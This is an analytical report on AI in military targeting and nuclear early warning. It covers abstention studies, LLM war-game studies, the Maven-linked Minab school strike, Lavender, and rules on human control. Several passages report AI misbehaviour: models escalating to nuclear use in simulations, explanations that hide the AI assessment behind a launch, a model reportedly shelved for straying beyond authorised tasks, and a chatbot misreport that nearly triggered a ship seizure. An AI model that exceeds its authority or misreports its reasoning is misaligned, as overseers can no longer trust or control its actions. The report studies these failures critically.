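Training encourages models to guess. *Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that developers mainly train them to score well on benchmarks, and that even large models often fail to abstain when they should. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess that might be right scores higher on average than abstaining. A guess with a 25% chance of success, for example, earns 0.25 points on average. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average.

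Designers can also tell a model when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer four-way multiple-choice questions only if they were more than a given percentage confident. The rule is simple, but the wording the researchers used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, a model that followed the rule would never answer, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, but only 13 of the 20 paraphrases made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time. A team that rewords an instruction, or moves it to a new model, would have to test it again.

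### False and contradictory information

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compared several kinds of degradation using small language models that answer questions from supplied documents. Partly degrading the documents reduced exact matches only from 56.9% to 54.9% of the questions the models answered. The researchers also created misleading documents by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Instructing the models to abstain did not work with these documents.

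This is to be expected, because the altered passage is as fluent and specific as the original, and a reader can spot the change only by comparing it with something else. Two of the five methods in the study make such a comparison by asking the model the same question again without the documents. That could expose a false date for a famous battle, but a model has no background knowledge of whether missiles took off four minutes ago, so a warning has to be compared with data from another sensor.

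Earlier statements in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains when it lacks the evidence to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models neutral evidence, sometimes after a turn in which the assistant had confidently stated an answer. That turn cut Gemma's abstention by 31.9 percentage points. When a user insisted on a claim, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, possibly because the user was asking the models to confirm something they couldn't. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the wording. In a warning centre, a system that has reported a launch could become less likely to report doubt when the next readings are inconclusive.

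There are fewer military tests. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 battlefield decisions based on wars since 1945. They removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the tactical information, or added contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. They call the drop in performance when information was removed "catastrophic". Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations of the laws of war, which seems to conflict with the robot study. Reasoning may help a model apply a rule it already has without helping it notice a missing fact.

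Li and colleagues scored decisions on target selection, use of resources, timing and protecting one's own forces. None of these categories directly rewards a model for asking for more information, which may be the best decision when 80% of the facts are missing. The test therefore measures how well models guess, but not whether they stop when they have too little information.

Nazir and Imtiaz support a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which unusual inputs to a nuclear command system would automatically slow it down. This would create time to check the inputs, which suits a country that can safely wait. But convincing forged data wouldn't trigger the slowdown, and an enemy planning a real attack could deliberately trigger it by feeding the system unusual inputs.

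### Strong forecasters and attacks that never happened

AI systems judge probabilities very well in some settings. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

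Answering forecasting questions is much easier than judging a missile warning. Forecasters have time to search news, statistics and similar past cases. The outcomes eventually become known, so developers can find out which methods are overconfident and correct them. A single bad miss also has little effect on an average over many questions. A missile warning arrives through a few closed channels, leaves minutes to respond and may have been faked by an enemy. One confident mistake could start a war.

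Forecasting skill may be more useful for estimating the starting odds of an attack, which depend on the kind of political information that forecasting programs handle well.

There are no real nuclear attacks on which to train an AI system to recognise one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives this as one reason governments won't trust AI with nuclear decisions. Developers can use data from regular missile tests and satellite launches, but they have to simulate everything that would make an attack different, such as its scale, its timing, and any jamming or decoys.

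Testers can measure false alarms on real days without an attack, but they can measure detection only on simulated attacks. A system that detects 99% of simulated attacks could be much less likely to detect a real one, and no peacetime test would reveal this. An enemy would also have good reason to attack in a way that the simulations left out.

Training on simulations could also make some false alarms worse. In November 1979, simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's screens. A classifier trained on similar simulations would probably have treated those data as an excellent match for an attack and reported very high confidence.

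No one can check the calibration of a system that assigns a 99.9% probability to an attack. Testing whether about one in a thousand such alarms is false would require thousands of them with known outcomes, and NORAD had only four serious alarms in 18 months.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have no real cases to study, so they have put language models in charge of fictional or simulated countries. *Managing Escalation* summarises an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five models each played eight nations. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, which was sometimes nuclear.

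The best-known newer study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline.

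In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent back down only 25% of the time.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full strategic war |
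|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This is the most relevant result for launch on warning, which always involves a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

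Critics have objected to the way the press reported the 95% and to the game itself. Payne uses the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, as does the King's College London headline *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). In both uses, the figure is a share of whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, or 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. According to a critical essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military facilities, or anything more severe, in at most 11% of its actions.

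The essay mainly criticizes how Payne simulated accidents. Once a model made a nuclear move, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme, and never with a milder one. These replacements happened 46 times and caused two of the three full-scale wars. Both wars were attributed to GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Payne discloses this, but the 14% in the table includes both wars.

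*AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) mentions a RAND researcher who questioned whether the design encouraged escalation. It appears to have done so, because territory moved towards whichever side took the more escalatory action, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Payne responds to a related complaint, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by noting that the three models behaved very differently under identical conditions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but rules that favour escalation could still have raised the rate of escalation for all three.

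The study also had no human players. In the more intense scenario of Schneider and colleagues' war game, 9% of human teams used nuclear weapons, but this is a poor comparison because none of those teams faced a live opponent.

Nuclear use was far rarer when researchers asked for one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. They had no opponent and no points to win, but they also could not ask for more information or consult an ally. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses.

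The models' answers were also inconsistent. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from a setting the researchers chose, which lets models vary their answers at random. A military user could turn it down, which would make the advice more consistent but not more accurate. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

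The language of the question can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a deliberately amoral prompt in several languages. Three Claude models launched 52 times in English and 5 times in 180 runs in Japanese. Asking them to reason in Japanese reduced launches even when the prompt was in English. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched almost every time in every language. A model's advice should change with the evidence of an attack, which does not depend on the language of the question.

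Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). AI Frontiers argues that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine against their own judgement on the most important decision of their lives. That is probably true of leaders who have already formed a judgement, but a leader with four minutes and one source of information may not have done so, and people in experiments often accept wrong advice.

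Nazir and Imtiaz describe a slower way that games might affect real decisions. If a model recommends a pre-emptive strike in six out of ten simulations, planners may carry that number into their view of a real crisis. Payne's results carry the same risk. Nazir and Imtiaz themselves write that his study "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", although Jensen and colleagues found that models nearly always avoided nuclear use. Payne's game is better evidence that a model's restraint can vanish when the rules or the deadline change than of how often a real adviser would recommend a strike.

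### Varying the warning itself

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues varied how reliable a warning of attack was. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises the closest test, an undergraduate thesis that gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators and an AI system's assessment of them. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI system put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

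When the AI system had been reliable in the four earlier crises, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four out of ten. Neither model launched without an AI assessment. Human volunteers showed the same pattern more weakly, with 31.4% launching with the assessment and 8.8% without it. Even if the 67% had been accurate, the odds would have been only two to one, which would justify a strike only if striking wrongly were less than twice as bad as failing to act.

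Among volunteers who had seen the AI system fail once, only 9.1% launched, about the same as with no AI system. The language models also launched less often after a failure. This suggests that a language model can adjust to a source's record if given that record. But the test had only ten runs per condition and used two models that are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how strongly a current model would adjust.

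The models' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their decisions. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, the explanation left out the AI assessment and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. An officer reading that explanation would have thought there were two independent reasons for alarm, when both came from one false assessment.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), models played a strategy game with an early-warning signal for nuclear launches, but the signal never went off, so the game did not test how models react to a warning. The signal worked only if a player could see an enemy missile silo at the moment of launch. In each of the 46 matches that ended with a nuclear launch, the winner launched once and the loser, unaware that a missile was coming, never launched. The paper leaves open whether a working signal would lead to counter-launches.

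A better experiment would show current models the same alarm many times, changing only the sensor's stated false-alarm rate, and check whether their recommendations shift as much as Bayes' rule requires. A second version would keep the stated rate fixed but make the sensor less reliable without telling the models, as happens in a real fault.

### Systems that exceed their authority

AI agents add a new form of unauthorised use, in which a system uses access granted for one task to do another. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) describes a model that OpenAI reportedly held back partly because it had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Bad information could make such behaviour more likely. For example, a robot controller that can't find the object it was told to move, and builds a workaround instead of stopping, may end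 up doing something nobody approved. An instruction to stay within limits protects against this only as far as the model follows it. A coded lock works on software as it does on a submarine captain, provided the system can't obtain the code.

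## AI-assisted military systems in use, and the rules on human control

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets, but outsiders can't test these systems the way researchers test a language model. Public information about them comes from officials speaking anonymously, companies defending their products, and investigators with no access to the command posts. Most of it concerns the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026.

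### Maven and the pace of strikes

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It merges more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video and radar, into one display. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. US Central Command (Centcom) ran the American campaign. Its leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans had the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

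The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. These figures don't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because planners drew up much of the list beforehand and many people can review targets at once. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that targets were legitimate, but he gave no measurements.

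Maven recognises objects in images much less reliably than people do. Military Times reports an accuracy of roughly 60%, based on Pentagon data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers scored about 84% on the same kind of task, and that the software's accuracy fell below 30% in snow, an ordinary form of degraded information. This weakness probably mattered little in the war's worst known error, because the software was working from an old record and didn't need to recognise anything.

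### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They described a series of missed chances:

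1. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls.
2. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting.
3. Staff fed the site into Maven under its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
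4. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time for final checks. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the list-making that used to take hours.
5. No specialist in protecting civilians reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one.

Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Both accounts may be right, since software can work as specified while its users count on a check it doesn't perform. This is the kind of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

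Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. Such a check was technically possible at least by late 2026. It would have caught the Minab error only with access to the 2019 note or a recent image.

A United Nations fact-finding mission described the faulty intelligence differently. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and called the American conduct reckless. The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A rule against basing targets on old records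 would catch a misclassified building, but it could miss a false report of a commander's location that is only hours old. Catching that report takes a second source.

The Pentagon's report might settle the question, but it was still unpublished in late November. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In July, members of Congress called for its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

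The role of any particular AI model is also unclear. Military Times reported in March that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged in a court case using AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran. None of this shows that a language model ranked the school. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, but this was an opinion, not a finding (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

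Former military officials have blamed humans rather than AI for the strike, because people had curated the stale data. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks arguing over who decided misses the greater risk. He told O'Connor that past errors often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, that AI could speed up such errors, and that checking the results afterwards matters most.

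### How many people died at Minab

Iranian officials have given several incompatible figures.

| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Independent investigators, reported in September | 157 | 123 |
| Iran's mission to the UN, November | 168 | Counted together with teachers |
| President Pezeshkian, November 27 | Not given | 168 |
| Iranian government spokeswoman | 182 (168 pupils and 14 staff) | 168 |

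The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, breaks it down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one short of the stated total. The UN mission cited the prosecutor's figures in September, as Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* notes. The investigators counted one more death and three more children than the prosecutor, perhaps partly because they counted children rather than pupils.

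In March, 168 was already circulating as the total death toll. Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes* still uses it that way, for children and teachers together. Babnet's *بزشكيان يحمّل واشنطن وتل أبيب مسؤولية مقتل 168 تلميذاً في ميناب* (2026) shows the president and the spokeswoman applying it to children alone. Repetition has probably turned an early total into a count of children. The best current estimate is 156 or 157 dead, including 120 to 123 children.

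### What checking would have cost

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 records on a target list is wrong in the way the Minab record was, so a list of 13,000 targets contains 26 such errors. A reviewer who consults only the same database would find none of them, however long the review took. One who looks at a recent image and searches for the address online might find nine in ten, leaving two or three. The Minab school was easy to find because it had its own website.

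At half an hour per target, such a review would take 6,500 hours, or 27 people working eight hours a day for 30 days. A 90% staff cut left fewer than 20 people in the civilian-protection teams, which implies there had been up to 200. On these assumptions, the Pentagon had enough people to do the review before the cuts. The half hour is a guess, and the officials were unsure whether a review by those teams would have raised questions about Minab, but the speed of the campaign alone doesn't explain why nobody checked.

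In the same war, a late check did stop one operation. According to an intelligence report in the spring, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst had then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives this account, based on CNN's interviews with four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

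The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. A chatbot's guess about a cargo manifest would have made many officers cautious, but a finished report in the usual format looked as if someone had checked it. Unlike a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, the officials who stopped the operation were not under fire and had time to go back to the source.

### Review time in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham quoting six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program used in Israel's war in Gaza to rate how likely residents were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred and accepted the program as about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming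 that the target was a man.

If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. Checking whether the target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a male civilian with a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about whether that person knew anything beyond what the program supplied. The military has not published review times or error rates that would answer the question.

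### What AI may do in nuclear command

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and wanted to bring it into the nuclear systems architecture (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*, Federation of American Scientists). He promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

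The word "informing" extends the promise back to the warning data. Cotton's statement could mean that a person must examine the sensor evidence before it reaches the president, or only that an officer must see the software's conclusion and pass it on. An officer who sees only the conclusion would have no basis for disagreeing with it.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" that would do much of this work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds, preferably two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst who approves them, to a person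 who supervises, or straight into an automated process. One product would cover several degrees of delegation, and switching between them could be as simple as changing a setting.

The notice also calls for high-confidence notifications about objects that are close together, including when the data are degraded (ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026)). That is reasonable if the software can fall back on another sensor that still works. If every source is impaired, a calibrated system should report less confidence, and a buyer who demands confident alerts anyway is asking for overconfidence, which makes deferral fail. Including intelligence reports is also risky because a report like the one about the Chinese ship would enter the calculation as evidence, and the final score might not show that it was partly based on a chatbot's mistake.

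### The case for and against AI in missile warning

Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, says AI software could sift more data than analysts can handle in a crisis and compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This comparison might have helped in September 1983, when sunlight on clouds caused the false alarm, but would not have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip corrupted messages downstream of the sensors. Hays also favours using AI, provided that people keep meaningful control, and describes it as both the greatest opportunity and the greatest challenge in modernising the command system.

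The strongest benefit is the time saved. In Barrett and colleagues' model, halving the average time needed to resolve a false alarm squares the fraction still unresolved when a decision is due. That fraction would fall from about 40% to 16% for false alarms of a submarine attack on the United States, and from about 0.3% to 0.001% for land-based missiles. It would hardly fall for false alarms of a submarine attack on Russia, where leaders have almost no time to decide.

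This gain depends on the software resolving alarms correctly and on leaders using the time it saves to think. But a government that learns it can assess a warning in one minute may plan to respond sooner, or its rival may fear that it will. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that if AI shortens the time for decisions so much that people need AI to keep up, it is unclear what human control still means. Like Shanahan, she warns that AI used in intelligence analysis and targeting could influence leaders without being part of the launch system.

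The case for AI is strongest where software adds a check and an officer can still see the original sensor data. Software that looks for radar faults, for example, can wrongly reassure an officer, but it does not replace the other evidence. AI is hardest to justify when it combines sensor data into a single score, because the score can hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that showed the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false.

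### Would the rules have changed anything?

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep a human in control. Cases like Minab, where a human was in control but had degraded information, are the real test of that promise.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect at Minab | Effect if a false warning misleads a president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Outside its scope | None, since a human decides |
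| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards | Outside its scope | None, though it could help against a forged order |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear states should keep command systems that use AI under human control | Outside its scope | None, since a human decides |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and realistic testing of weapons | None, since people approved the target | Outside its scope |
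| Duty under the law of war to verify targets | Everything feasible to confirm that a target is military | Would have prevented the strike if followed | Does not address whether a warning is true |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had said so together. The commitment is worth having because it rules out a fully automatic launch system, which governments have considered building. But it is a political statement that does not define human control or include any means of verification, and it covers only the final decision to use the weapons, not the decisions leading up to it.

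Section 1638 more specifically states American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards in three areas: how weapons function, how crews validate communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision takes positive human action. All three concern what happens to a weapon or an order. The second would apply to a launch order forged with AI, so the section offers some protection against unauthorised use. It offers almost none against an accident that starts with a false warning, because the president's order would be genuine. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have gone further and barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill, which did not pass in that Congress, also dealt with the launch rather than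 the warning.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that their command systems would remain under human control and would not start a nuclear attack on their own. The resolution was not binding, and the United States and Russia, whose promises would matter most, voted against it. In 2026 American and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI, but their proposal does not commit either government.

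The Pentagon's directive does not apply to the Minab strike because it governs weapons that can select and engage targets, and a Tomahawk flies to the target it is given. Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition, even if its recommendation effectively decides what is struck. Extending the directive's requirement for realistic testing to such software would be useful, because a test on records known to be out of date would have shown Centcom's staff that Maven did not flag them.

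The older duty to verify targets, which applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision, would have made a difference if followed. The UN mission judged the United States by this standard. The duty applied on February 28 but did not prevent the strike, so the weakness was in compliance. Civilian-protection reviews, a practical way of complying, had become routine after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. They were never mandatory, so Hegseth could cut the staff without breaking a rule.

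### Fail-safe reviews

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear systems, and the systems connected to them, for ways that nuclear weapons could be used accidentally, inadvertently or without authorisation. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She argues that these assumptions may no longer hold. She also points out that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

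Such reviews have led to changes before. In the early 1990s an American commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, recommended that submarine crews should need a code from outside the boat to fire their missiles, to prevent unauthorised use. The Navy later installed locks that require one. Finding a shared data feed is harder, because it may be in a system that nobody classes as nuclear. Hays notes that responsibility for American nuclear command is still divided among several organisations, although the head of Strategic Command formally leads it.

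A review every ten years would also be too slow for software. If a contractor updated a warning model monthly, 120 versions would go into service between reviews, so reviewers would have to set tests for the operators to repeat after each update. Governments would probably keep the results secret, so a review could make a country's own system safer without reassuring its rivals. Unlike Saltini and Pan's numerical ceiling, though, a review doesn't require a trustworthy estimate of the chance of disaster. Reviewers can start by checking where each piece of data on a decision-maker's screen came from and when someone last confirmed it. The same check of Centcom's target list might have turned up the unconnected system that held the analyst's note about the school.
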